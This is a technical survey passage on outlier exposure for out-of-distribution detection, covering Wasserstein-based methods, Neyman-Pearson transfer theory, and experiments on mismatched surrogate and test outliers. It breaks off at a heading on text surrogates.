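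W-DOE trains on the distribution in the ball with the highest regret instead of the highest loss. The regret for a distribution is the model's average outlier loss on it minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve on it. Wang and colleagues argue that this avoids wasting effort on outliers that no model can fit. With the usual outlier loss, though, there are no such outliers. A network whose last layer contains only zeros predicts every class with equal probability for every input, so it has the minimum loss on any distribution. Wang and colleagues subtract that minimum from the loss, which makes the regret and the loss identical. Distributions that place outliers on ID data therefore have a regret as high as their loss.

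The guarantee for W-DOE, Theorem 5, is therefore nearly the same as DAL's. It contains a worst-case risk, the remaining shift L · max(W(A, T) − ρ, 0), a sampling error, and the lowest achievable outlier loss on T, which is zero. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that broader coverage of outliers gives a much tighter bound than OE's. Coverage here means the set of distributions in the ball, not a limit on the density ratio. But the worst-case risk grows as the ball gets larger, which can make the bound looser, as for T1 in the toy example. They leave this growth out of their conclusion and mention it only later, when they treat DOE as W-DOE with a very large radius.

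W-DOE fixes a penalty coefficient γ, set to 4 for CIFAR, instead of a radius. When it searches for harmful weight changes, it subtracts γ times the squared change in the features. It uses one weight change for all surrogates in a batch and updates it with a single gradient step. This saves computation, but it can reach only a small part of any Wasserstein ball, so the training loss may be far below the worst case.

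Their one-dimensional simulation illustrates the shift between surrogate and real outliers more convincingly than it illustrates the benefit of worst-case training. ID data follow a normal distribution with mean −2.5, real outliers have mean 0.5, and all standard deviations are 0.5. With the boundary halfway between the ID data and the surrogates, the detector misses about 2%, 16% and 50% of the real outliers when the surrogate mean is 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, respectively. To show the effect of worst-case training, they move the boundary for surrogate mean 3.5 towards the ID data by ρ, which lowers the error. But the worst-case objective does not imply that the boundary moves by exactly ρ. Because the samples are cut off at three standard deviations, the ID data end at −1, and any positive radius favours a boundary there or slightly further inside the ID data.

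The next table gives the average FPR95 over five runs on CIFAR for the three methods. All three use the same score, the largest class output before the softmax.

| ID data | OE | DOE | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.02% | 5.60% | 4.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.17% | 26.48% | 23.55% |

These gains over OE, 1.25 and 11.62 points, are much smaller than the 8.33 and 20.27 points in the paper's introduction, probably because the introduction's comparison used OE's default score. On CIFAR-100, DOE achieves three quarters of the improvement without the Wasserstein constraint. Stability was one of the reasons for adding the constraint, but it made little difference to the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.94 points for W-DOE and 0.98 for DOE.

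Wang and colleagues also tested surrogates that contained some ID data. On CIFAR-10, when 10% of the surrogates were ID data, W-DOE had an FPR95 of 30.82%, compared with 40.51% for OE. At 50%, W-DOE did worse than OE, with 60.87% against 56.51%. The trade-off in ρ may explain this result. When the surrogates contain more ID data, smaller changes by the worst-case search are enough to train the network to reject inputs it should accept.

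## Outlier distributions that call for the same detector

The Wasserstein bound gets worse as the test outliers move away from the surrogates, whatever the direction. But distant surrogates are still good enough for a developer if the same detector is best for both distributions, which can happen even when the two barely overlap.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the goal is to find the detector with the lowest miss (Type II error) rate among those with a false alarm (Type I error) rate of at most α. If we know the distributions, a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 gives the solution. The likelihood ratio at x is the density of the outliers there divided by the density of the ID data. This is not the density ratio in the coverage conditions, which compares test outliers with surrogates. The best detector flags x if the likelihood ratio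 is at least λ, where λ makes the false alarm rate exactly α.

The proof compares F, the region that this detector flags, with F′, the region that any other permitted detector flags.

1. In the part of F outside F′, the likelihood ratio is at least λ, so the outlier probability of this part is at least λ times its ID probability.
2. In the part of F′ outside F, the ratio is below λ, so the outlier probability is at most λ times the ID probability.
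3. F has an ID probability of α and F′ has at most α, so the part only in F has at least as much ID probability as the part only in F′. It therefore has at least as much outlier probability too, and F catches at least as many outliers as F′.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that if the developer weighs the two errors against each other instead of limiting one, the same ratio is still optimal and only the threshold changes. The ratio also gives the best possible AUROC and FPR95.

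Nobody knows the density of the test outliers, so developers estimate the likelihood ratio from surrogates. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for individual pixels, using outlier exposure to supply the surrogates. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that an ideal binary classifier of ID data against surrogates ranks inputs exactly by their likelihood ratio.

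Ordinary outlier exposure comes close to this ranking but does not match it. Let q(x) be the probability that x comes from the ID data and not from the surrogates. The ideal network under the outlier exposure loss gives class y the probability

q(x) · P(y | x, ID) + (1 − q(x))/K.

The maximum softmax probability therefore also depends on how ambiguous the class is. With ten classes, an input with q = 0.9 and two equally likely classes scores 0.46, while an input with q = 0.5 and a certain class scores 0.55. The detector would flag the ambiguous input first, although the other is much more likely to be an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in experiments that the two kinds of training performed similarly when everything else was equal, so the lemma is a reasonable guide to outlier exposure.

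### Distant outliers with the same threshold

Let the ID data follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the surrogates follow N(1, 1). The likelihood ratio is e^(x − 0.5), which increases with x, so the best detector flags everything above a threshold. A false alarm limit of 5% puts this threshold at 1.645. If the outliers follow N(5, 1) instead, the ratio is e^(5x − 12.5), which also increases with x, so the best detector is the same.

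Kalan and Kpotufe use a similar example to contrast this problem with ordinary classification. If the goal were to minimize the sum of the two error rates, the best threshold would be 0.5 for N(1, 1) and 2.5 for N(5, 1). With a limit on false alarms, the ID data alone determine the threshold, and the surrogates are needed only to show on which side the outliers lie.

The table lists four possible distributions of the test outliers and the total variation distance of each from the surrogate distribution. It compares the best detector for the surrogates with the best detector for each test distribution, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

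| Test outliers | Total variation | Best detector flags | Lowest miss rate | Miss rate of the surrogates' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1), same as surrogates | 0 | Above 1.645 | 74% | 74% |
| N(5, 1) | 0.95 | Above 1.645 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| N(1, 0.25) | 0.32 | Between 1.18 and 1.49 | 81% | 90% |
| N(−5, 1) | 0.997 | Below −1.645 | 0.04% | 100% |

The detector misses most of the surrogates but almost none of the outliers from N(5, 1), which are much easier to tell from ID data. Outliers from N(1, 0.25) are far closer to the surrogates and have the same mean, but they require a different detector. They cluster so tightly around 1 that their likelihood ratio peaks at x = 1.33 and then falls.

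With outliers from N(−5, 1), the ratio decreases with x and the surrogates' detector fails completely. The developer could guard against this by flagging everything beyond ±1.96, which also has a false alarm rate of 5% and misses only 0.1% of outliers from either N(5, 1) or N(−5, 1). But this detector misses 83% of the surrogates, compared with 74% for the surrogates' detector, so training on the surrogates would not select it.

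### Conditions for a shared detector

When the ID data stay the same, the general condition given in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) is that the surrogates' likelihood ratio is a strictly increasing function of the test outliers' likelihood ratio. Both ratios then rank all inputs in the same order, so the best detectors are the same at every α. In the Gaussian example, the surrogates' ratio is e² times the fifth root of the ratio for N(5, 1).

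The condition also covers surrogates that contain some ID inputs. If a share ε of the surrogates comes from the ID distribution, the likelihood ratio changes from r to (1 − ε)r + ε, which increases with r, so the best detector remains the same. In practice, contamination can still do a lot of damage, as it did in the W-DOE experiments, because a network trained on a finite contaminated sample may be far from the ideal detector that the theory describes.

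Scott extends this result to the case where ID inputs are more likely to be mislabelled the more they resemble outliers. He treats the correctly labelled ID inputs as representative of all ID inputs, which is true only if every ID input is equally likely to be mislabelled. The developer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on a separate, clean ID sample.

Scott's main theorem concerns a limit on the share of all deployment inputs that the detector flags, which suits a developer whose staff can inspect only a limited number of alarms. The method learns to rank inputs from labelled training data and sets the threshold using unlabelled deployment inputs. The detector approaches the best one as both samples grow, if the training data cover the region where deployment inputs fall and some regularity conditions hold. The density ratio between deployment and training inputs may be unbounded.

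However, one version of the theorem requires an estimate of the outlier probability that is accurate everywhere in the training distribution's support, even where training data are extremely rare. In the Gaussian example, half of the outliers from N(5, 1) lie above 5, but a sample of 10,000 surrogates would contain on average only 0.3 points in that region. An accurate estimate there has to rely on assumptions about how smoothly the outlier probability changes.

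Kalan and Kpotufe need the surrogate and test problems to agree only at the chosen false alarm limit α. The problems share their best detectors exactly when the region flagged by the surrogates' best detector at α is also the set of all points where the test outliers' likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. The surrogate and test ratios may still rank the inputs inside this region in different orders, and likewise the inputs outside it. The result assumes that for each ratio some threshold gives a false alarm rate of exactly α, and it considers only detectors that flag every point where the ID density is zero.

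### Flagging every region without ID data

The last restriction deals with the earlier problem, in which two detectors fit the training data equally well but disagree in regions that contain only test outliers.

In one of Kalan and Kpotufe's examples, the ID density is triangular on [−2, 2] with its peak at 0, the surrogates are uniform on [1, 2], and the test outliers are uniform on [4/3, 8/3]. With a false alarm limit of 1/32 (the paper gives 1/16, which does not match its threshold), one of the best detectors for the surrogates flags everything from 1.5 upwards and everything below −2. It misses half of the surrogates and 12.5% of the test outliers. Another detector flags only [1.5, 2]. It has the same false alarm and surrogate miss rates, but it accepts everything above 2 and misses 62.5% of the test outliers. The restriction excludes this detector because there are no ID data above 2.

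In the toy example with ID data on [0, 1], the restriction alone ensures that every permitted detector flags everything outside [0, 1], so it catches T1 to T4 without any help from the surrogates.

To apply the restriction, the developer must know where the ID density is zero, and no one can determine this from a sample. Suppose the ID data follow N(0, 1), the surrogates are uniform on [1, 2] and the test outliers are uniform on [5, 6]. The normal density is positive everywhere, so the restriction excludes no detector. With a 5% limit on false positives, the best detector for the surrogates flags about [1.46, 2] and misses every test outlier.

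Cutting off the ID distribution at ±5 removes about one input in 1.7 million. The ID density beyond 5 is then zero, so every permitted detector catches all the test outliers. The guaranteed miss rate falls from 100% to 0, even though a sample of 50,000 inputs from the original ID distribution would have a 97% chance of containing none beyond ±5.

If outliers keep a known distance from the ID data, a developer could estimate the support, as in Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results, but would no longer need the surrogates. The restriction is therefore most useful for describing what training should achieve.

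### The transfer exponent

Even if both outlier distributions have the same best detector, learning it takes far fewer samples from some surrogates than from others. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), by Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe, introduced the transfer exponent to measure this in ordinary classification. Kalan and Kpotufe adapted it to outlier detection.

Let h_A be the detector in the class with the lowest surrogate miss rate under the false alarm limit. If several detectors tie, take the one that misses the most test outliers. The excess miss rate of another detector h, on either distribution, is its miss rate minus that of h_A, or zero if the difference is negative. The transfer exponent is a number κ such that, for some constant C,

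(excess test miss rate of h)^κ ≤ C · (excess surrogate miss rate of h)

for every detector h in the class whose false alarm rate is at most slightly above α. If κ = 1, halving the excess on surrogates halves the limit on the excess for test outliers. If κ = 5, halving the limit requires reducing the surrogate excess by a factor of 32.

Kalan and Kpotufe construct an example for every κ ≥ 1. The ID data follow N(−1, 1), the test outliers are uniform on [0, 1], and the surrogates have density κx^(κ−1) on [0, 1]. Each detector flags points in [t, 1], and the false alarm limit is the ID probability of [0, 1], which is 13.6%. The detector with t = 0 is best for both outlier distributions. A detector with a larger t misses a fraction t of the test outliers and a fraction t^κ of the surrogates, so the exponent is κ and C = 1.

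For κ = 5, only one surrogate in 100,000 lies below 0.1, although 10% of the test outliers do. A detector that misses a tenth of the test outliers could therefore get almost perfect results on surrogates. The density ratio has no finite bound here because the surrogate density falls to zero at x = 0, but the exponent still gives a guarantee.

The surrogates are uninformative here because so few of them lie near the decision boundary. This gives more direct support for choosing surrogates close to the boundary than POEM's Gaussian theorem does.

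Transfer also depends on the direction, which a symmetric measure such as total variation cannot capture. If we swap the two distributions, so that the surrogates are uniform and the test outliers have density 5x⁴, a detector that misses 10% of the surrogates misses only 0.001% of the test outliers. The exponent is now 1/5. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) notes that when the exponent is below 1, data from another distribution can be more useful than data from the target itself.

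In the Gaussian example with threshold detectors and test outliers drawn from N(5, 1), κ is 1 and C is about 3.9, even though the total variation distance is 0.95.

### The excess error of the surrogates' best detector

The exponent compares other detectors with h_A, which may be a poor choice for the test outliers. Kalan and Kpotufe therefore use a second quantity, Δ. It is the test miss rate of h_A minus the lowest test miss rate that any detector in the class can achieve under the same false alarm limit.

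For the toy example with ID data on [0, 1] and surrogates on [2, 3], κ = 1 with C = 2 is valid for all three hypothesis classes in the table and all four test distributions. Only Δ differs, and the table gives its values for a 5% false alarm limit.

| Detectors accept | T1, on [2, 2.5] | T2, on [2.5, 3.5] | T3, on [3, 4] | T4, on [−2, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
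| One interval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A union of two intervals | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the threshold row, h_A has zero excess error on T4 even though its miss rate is 100%, because every threshold detector that accepts the ID data misses all of T4. A guarantee on excess error is useful only if the class contains a good detector for the test outliers.

### How many surrogates replace a test outlier

Kalan and Kpotufe prove a lower bound that applies to every learning method, including methods that also have some test outliers. Let d be the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, at least 3, and let n_S and n_T be the numbers of surrogates and test outliers in the training data. For any κ ≥ 1, any Δ and any method that nearly respects the false alarm limit, there are distributions with these properties for which the expected excess test miss rate is at least a constant times

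min{ Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2κ)), (d/n_T)^(1/2) }.

The proof for small d uses three points. The ID data put probability α on each of x₁ and x₂ and the rest on x₀, so the detector can flag x₁ or x₂ but not both. The test outliers fall on one of these with probability (1 + ε)/2 and on the other with probability (1 − ε)/2. For the surrogates, the probabilities are (1 + ε^κ)/2 and (1 − ε^κ)/2, respectively. Flagging the wrong point raises the test miss rate by ε, and the learner needs on the order of 1/ε^(2κ) surrogates to identify the right one.

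With ε = 0.1 and κ = 1, the surrogates split 55% to 45%, and the learner needs a few hundred of them to tell which point is right. With κ = 5, they split 50.0005% to 49.9995%, and the learner needs around ten billion. The term Δ comes from a similar construction in which the surrogates are the same whichever point is right, so the learner can't tell which it is from any number of them.

The next table ignores constants and assumes d = 10, Δ = 0 and a million surrogates. The last column gives the number of test outliers that would give the same rate.

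| κ | Excess test miss rate | Equivalent number of test outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 460 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 100 |

When κ = 5, a million surrogate outliers help no more than 100 test outliers would. Matching the rate for κ = 1 would take 10²⁶ surrogates.

These are worst-case rates. In the example with density κx^(κ−1), the learner could flag everything from the smallest surrogate up to 1. With κ = 5 and a million surrogates, this misses about 6% of the test outliers on average, far fewer than 32%. The rates also depend on the hypothesis class. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) shows that without any shift, some classes always allow rates faster than 1/√n, whereas in ordinary classification no class with more than one classifier does.

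### A procedure that matches the lower bound

A learner with a few test outliers does not need to know κ or Δ to match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. Kalan and Kpotufe give the following procedure:

1. Among detectors that meet the false alarm limit on the ID sample, with a small tolerance, find the one that misses the fewest surrogates.
2. Among the same detectors, find the one that misses the fewest test outliers in the training data.
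3. Compare both on these test outliers. Use the surrogates' detector unless it does worse by more than a constant times √(d/n_T), up to logarithmic factors, and otherwise use the other one.

The guarantee for the surrogates' detector follows from the definitions. Its miss rate on surrogates exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most about √(d/n_S). By the definition of the transfer exponent, its miss rate on test outliers then exceeds that of h_A by at most about (d/n_S)^(1/(2κ)), and Δ accounts for the errors of h_A itself. If the surrogates' detector is poor, the comparison in the last step limits the resulting error.

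The comparison is not very sensitive when samples are small. With d = 10 and 50 test outliers, √(d/n_T) is 0.45, so the surrogates' detector could have a miss rate on test outliers 40 percentage points higher and still compare favorably.

The guarantee on false alarms is also loose. With 50,000 ID inputs, d = 10 and 95% confidence, the theorem limits the false alarm rate to α plus 54 percentage points. Reducing this margin to one point would take about 250 million ID inputs. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) calls the bounds in earlier theory of this kind "often highly conservative". A developer can instead measure a fixed detector's false alarm rate directly, and 50,000 fresh ID inputs give an estimate accurate to about half a percentage point.

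Misses are a more serious problem, because a developer who uses outlier exposure has no test outliers. The procedure then has nothing to compare, and the bound reduces to Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2κ)). The developer can count the surrogates but cannot check κ or Δ. In the Gaussian example, the training data are the same whether the test outliers follow N(5, 1) or N(−5, 1). If the class contains thresholds in both directions, Δ is 0 for N(5, 1) and almost 1 for N(−5, 1).

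If the surrogates and the test outliers share their best detector and κ is finite, the excess test miss rate goes to zero as the number of surrogates grows. In some applications, these conditions may be easier to justify than closeness between the two distributions. For example, a developer might have reason to believe that a certain measurement always rises when a machine fails, but not know how far it will rise.

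### An algorithm for real data

The procedure above is hard to run because it minimizes a count of errors, which changes in jumps. In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe replace the count with a smoother loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. Keeping the average loss on ID data below α therefore keeps the false alarm rate below α, but this constraint can be very strict. With the exponential loss, if one ID input in 20 lies exactly on the decision boundary, the loss on those inputs alone is enough to reach a limit of 5%.

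Their theoretical procedure minimizes the loss on surrogates among detectors that do nearly as well as possible on the available test outliers. The bound has the same form as before, but with Rademacher complexity in place of the VC dimension. Its constants are so large that, with 50 test outliers and the theorem's δ set to 0.05, the part that depends on test outliers is at least three times the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous.

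The practical version, TLNP, works as follows:

1. Train a network on a weighted sum of the losses on test outliers, surrogates and ID data. Repeat this for 12 surrogate weights between 0 and 100, each time adjusting the ID weight until the false alarm rate is close to α.
2. Keep the networks whose miss rate on the test outliers in the training data is within 0.5/√n_T of the lowest, which is about 7 percentage points for 50 outliers.
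3. Choose the one that misses the fewest surrogates.

The table gives average miss rates on new test outliers after training with 50 test outliers and 2,500 surrogates. The false alarm limit was 10% for the financial data and 5% for the others.

| Test outliers | Surrogates | TLNP | Surrogates only | Test outliers only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, first region | Heavy rain nearby | 26% | 40% | 29% | 39% |
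| Heavy rain, second region | Heavy rain nearby | 18% | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| Heavy rain, NASA data | Heavy rain on another continent | 37% | 70% | 40% | 72% |
| Payment defaults, ages up to 36 | Defaults, ages 37 and over | 57% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Artificial Gaussian data | Same distribution | 45% | 42% | 60% | 42% |

The surrogates-only column is the closest to outlier exposure. On the NASA data, 50 test outliers were far more useful than 2,500 surrogates from another continent, and simply pooling the two sets was no better than using the surrogates alone. For the second region, the surrogates were more useful. Without test outliers, the developer could not have known which case applied.

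TLNP had the lowest miss rate on all four real tasks. Its gain on the financial data is surprising. Training on either source alone, or on both pooled, was only slightly better there than random flagging, which would miss 90%. The theory does not predict this gain from combining two sources that are weak separately.

### When the ID distribution changes too

So far the ID distribution has stayed the same after deployment. If it moves from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1), the detector with its threshold at 1.645 has a false alarm rate of 12.6% instead of 5%. With outliers from N(5, 1), the best detector still flags everything above a threshold, but the threshold must rise to 2.145 to bring the false alarm rate back to 5%.

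Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, study a learner with samples of ID data and outliers from both the old and the new setting. The difficulty is that a 5% limit on the old ID data may correspond to a limit of 2% or 20% on the new data. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Find the detectors that do well on the small new samples. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest false alarms on the old ID data, but do not demand a rate below α.
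2. From the remaining detectors, choose one that is nearly best on both the old and the new outliers. If there is none, choose the best one on the new outliers.

The old data can therefore reduce both kinds of error, and if the old data are misleading, the guarantee is about as good as the one for training on the new data alone. The bounds replace κ with the largest error on new data that a detector with a given error on old data can have. Kalan and colleagues show that this also leads to a bound in terms of the transfer exponent.

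They tested the method on heavy rain detection with 40 new inputs of each kind, 50 to 950 old ones and a false alarm limit of 10%. When the old data were informative, the method kept false alarms closer to the limit and missed fewer outliers than training on the new data alone. When the old data were uninformative, it performed about as well as training on the new data alone. The theorem does not cover these experiments because it requires more than 15,000 new ID inputs at this limit and δ = 0.05.

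A developer can usually collect new ID inputs after deployment, so the false alarm part of this work could apply to outlier exposure. The miss rate part still requires outliers from T.

### From finite VC dimension to neural networks

For large neural networks, these theorems give no useful bounds. A network with a million weights and 20 layers can have a VC dimension of about 200 million. With a million surrogates, d/n_S is then 200, and the bound exceeds 1 for every κ. Again ignoring constants, reducing the rate to 0.1 would require 20 billion surrogates for κ = 1 and 2 trillion for κ = 2.

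The lower bound applies to networks too. It shows that no method can do well on every pair of distributions with a given κ and Δ, but a network may still do well on particular pairs. The proof places the data on a few points that the class can label in any way, and photographs may be much easier.

The theory is more useful for a simple detector on top of fixed features. A linear detector with 512 features has VC dimension 513. With a million surrogates and Δ = 0, the rate is about 0.02 for κ = 1 and 0.47 for κ = 5. The developer must get the features from other data, because features that depend on the same surrogates would enlarge the effective hypothesis class. κ and Δ also depend on the features. If the features merge test outliers with ID data, every detector misses many of those outliers, and Δ can be zero for the same reason as with T4 and thresholds.

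The 2025 papers replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which stays finite for networks of any size if their weights and inputs are bounded. Most of their experiments used small networks, with 9 to 62 hidden units in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*. The sharper theorems also require a convex class, in which averaging the scores of two detectors gives another detector in the class. Networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, so both papers suggest using the class of all weighted averages of such networks, which has the same Rademacher complexity. However, ordinary training produces a single network and does not search this larger class. The proof that the two-stage method runs in polynomial time also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for linear detectors.

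Flexibility also affects Δ, which more surrogates cannot reduce. The equivalence result of Kalan and Kpotufe holds for a smaller class only if every detector in it flags all regions without ID data, but a class of ordinary networks contains many detectors that accept such regions. If the class is rich enough, Δ is at least the uncovered share of the test outliers, for the same reason that the shift error is in the diversity bound.

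## Experiments with mismatched outliers

The bounds give no useful numbers for large networks, but the quantities in them might still predict where a detector fails. If the distance between surrogate and test outliers predicts failure, detectors should miss more test outliers as that distance grows. Testing this requires experiments that deliberately vary the surrogates.

### What a fair test needs

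One surrogate set and one test set give a single data point, so an experiment on mismatched outliers needs several pairs, with the distance between the two sets measured for each pair. It also needs a baseline detector trained without outliers, and tuning that never uses the test outliers.

The comparison detector is necessary because some outliers are easy to catch without any surrogates. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) measured how far various test sets were from the ID data, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under two distributions. Detection got harder as this distance shrank. It was extremely hard when 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes served as ID data and the other 20 as outliers. Outliers that are far from the surrogates may also be far from the ID data, in which case a low miss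 rate doesn't show that the surrogates helped.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) comes close to this design. It trains CIFAR-100 classifiers with three different surrogate sets (street numbers, CIFAR-10 and generated near outliers) and compares them with a classifier trained without outliers. Only one test set, Tiny ImageNet, was new to all the classifiers. To keep tuning fair, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) chooses combinations of detectors using OpenOOD's surrogates instead of its test outliers.

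*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the original paper on the method, uses "false positive" to mean a false alarm, so its false positive rates are not comparable with FPR95.

### Training on shirts or sneakers

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) reports an early controlled study using pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite data on soil types (StatLog) and recordings of mobile radio spectrum under normal use and misuse. In each experiment, one class was the normal data, another supplied the training anomalies, and the remaining classes were separate test sets. They set every threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate.

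The experiments compared six models. Two of them, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, learn from normal data alone. Deep SVDD maps normal inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that land far from it, while the autoencoder flags inputs it reconstructs badly. The other four are versions of these two that also learn from labelled anomalies. None of them uses the uniform target of outlier exposure, but unfamiliar test outliers are a problem for them too.

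Their main measure, relative scoring bias, is the difference between the shares of anomalies that two detectors catch at the same false alarm limit. If Deep SVDD catches 13% of pullovers and its supervised version, Deep SAD, catches 90%, training on labelled anomalies has added 77 percentage points.

The table gives miss rates for Fashion-MNIST with tops as the normal class, averaged over 100 runs. The first column is for Deep SVDD and the others are for Deep SAD with different training anomalies.

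| Test outliers | No anomalies | Shirts | Sneakers | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullovers | 87% | 10% | 87% | 10% |
| Coats | 86% | 8% | 87% | 9% |
| Dresses | 83% | 76% | 84% | 77% |
| Bags | 51% | 62% | 20% | 37% |
| Trousers | 68% | 93% | 69% | 95% |
| Boots | 8% | 71% | 0% | 5% |
| Sandals | 70% | 74% | 1% | 8% |
| Average | 65% | 56% | 50% | 34% |

Shirts look much like tops, so they are surrogates close to the ID data. Training on them greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, but the detector then missed 71% of boots, which Deep SVDD had caught almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that a detector trained near the boundary will not always flag everything farther out. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of other footwear and bags and did almost no harm.

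The radio data gave a similar result. Training on one narrowband attack cut the miss rate on another narrowband attack from 98% to 7%, but raised it on two wideband attacks from 1% to 62% and 50%. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to the normal data changes the score more, and that these changes affect unseen anomalies unevenly.

The mixture of shirts and sneakers had the lowest average miss rate, as expected from the argument for diversity. But it also made trousers harder to detect than they were after training without any anomalies.

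When Deep SAD was trained on shirts, the share of boots it caught had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, compared with 1 or 2 points for pullovers and coats. How well it detected boots evidently depended partly on chance, as in the argument about two detectors that fit the training data equally well. It also depended on the type of model, since the supervised autoencoder trained on the same shirts missed only 10% of boots.

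### Does distance predict the misses?

Ye and colleagues also report an L² distance between each test class and the training anomalies as a measure of visual similarity. We can use their figures to compute rank correlations across the eight test classes for each choice of Fashion-MNIST training anomalies.

| Correlation of distance with | Shirts | Sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of Deep SVDD, without anomalies | −0.75 | 0.54 |
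| Miss rate of Deep SAD, with anomalies | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reduction in misses from using anomalies | −0.78 | −0.89 |

Distance from sneakers predicts the benefit of training on the anomalies better than it predicts the miss rate. The comparison detector is needed because, as the first row shows, this distance correlates with misses even for a detector trained without sneakers. This happens because the classes that look least like sneakers tend to look like tops. The correlations are over only eight classes, so a value below about 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

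The Wasserstein bound suggests a sharper prediction, because it can help only if the test outliers are closer to the surrogates than the ID data are. We can use the L² distance as a rough substitute for the Wasserstein distance. Shirts are 0.02 from tops. Only pullovers and coats are closer to shirts than that, and they are the only classes on which shirts helped much. Of the other six classes, five got worse and dresses improved by 7 points. Sneakers are 0.13 from tops, and every class that sneakers helped by more than a point was closer to them than that.

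The rule fails on the soil data. The normal class is very damp grey soil. Damp grey soil is 3.63 from the normal class and more than 4 from both red soil and grey soil. By the rule, training on damp grey soil should not have helped with either, but misses fell from 33% to 8% on red soil and from 55% to 8% on grey soil.

When the training anomalies were red soil, Deep SAD caught all of the class farthest from red soil, cotton crop, but missed 75% of the nearest, damp grey soil. This is the reverse of the order expected if detection worsens with distance from the training anomalies. Deep SAD probably missed so much damp grey soil because that class is even closer to the normal data than to red soil.

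No published study seems to have computed a divergence between surrogate and test outliers and correlated it with FPR95. Even Wang and colleagues, whose theorem depends on such a distance, did not measure it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a small experiment with mismatched outliers. A network was trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an explicit outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. The paper compares how well the network detected each remaining class with how similar that class's name is to the names of the training classes, as measured by the language model BERT. The network recognized bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, as outliers, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more similar to the known classes. However, similarity between names is an imperfect measure of similarity between pictures. "Mouse"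 may be close to "keyboard" because of computer mice, while the pictures show animals.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compares the largest feature activations of surrogates and test outliers. For CIFAR, the 300,000 images commonly used as surrogates had activations very similar to those of the test outliers, and outlier exposure helped greatly. On larger images, the activations were less similar. This is evidence that feature similarity matters, but the two settings differ in many other ways.

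### What the finite-sample theorem covers

Ye and colleagues prove how many validation inputs are enough to estimate the relative scoring bias. Suppose a share π of these inputs are anomalies. To estimate the bias within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (8/ε²) · [ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · ((2 − π)/π)² + C ],

where C depends on how quickly the distributions of the two detectors' scores change.

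The validation anomalies must come from the same distribution as the test anomalies. The theorem therefore shows how to measure a detector's advantage once representative test anomalies are available. It does not bound the miss rate on unseen kinds of anomalies, and it contains no term for the distance between training and test anomalies.

The sample-size bound is also very conservative. With π = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term alone requires about 1.3 million inputs, including about 130,000 anomalies. If both thresholds are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy with about 900 anomalies.

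### Photographs as surrogates for digits

The photographs in TIN-597 helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most kinds of test outliers, but not MNIST digits. For this experiment, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 passes over the data, using three random seeds with outlier exposure and three without. Each step of outlier exposure used 128 ID images and 256 surrogates, with an outlier weight of 0.5.

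Coverage in the strict sense cannot explain why outlier exposure fails on MNIST but succeeds on the other test sets, because TIN-597 should not cover the classes in any of them. Coverage in the network's feature space might explain the difference, if textures and scenes share features with the surrogates and handwritten digits do not.

Outliers that look nothing like photographs can still be easy to detect. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.6% on Gaussian noise and 97.7% on textures. Noise is at least as unlike photographs as digits are. These results compare outlier exposure only with another way of training on outliers, so they do not show how well the network would have detected noise without surrogates.

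Outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the training classes but looked different from the training images. The tests used STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain the same kinds of objects from other sources, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow. The penalty had apparently made the network less confident about anything that did not look like its training set, including objects it should have recognized.

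### Surrogates for text

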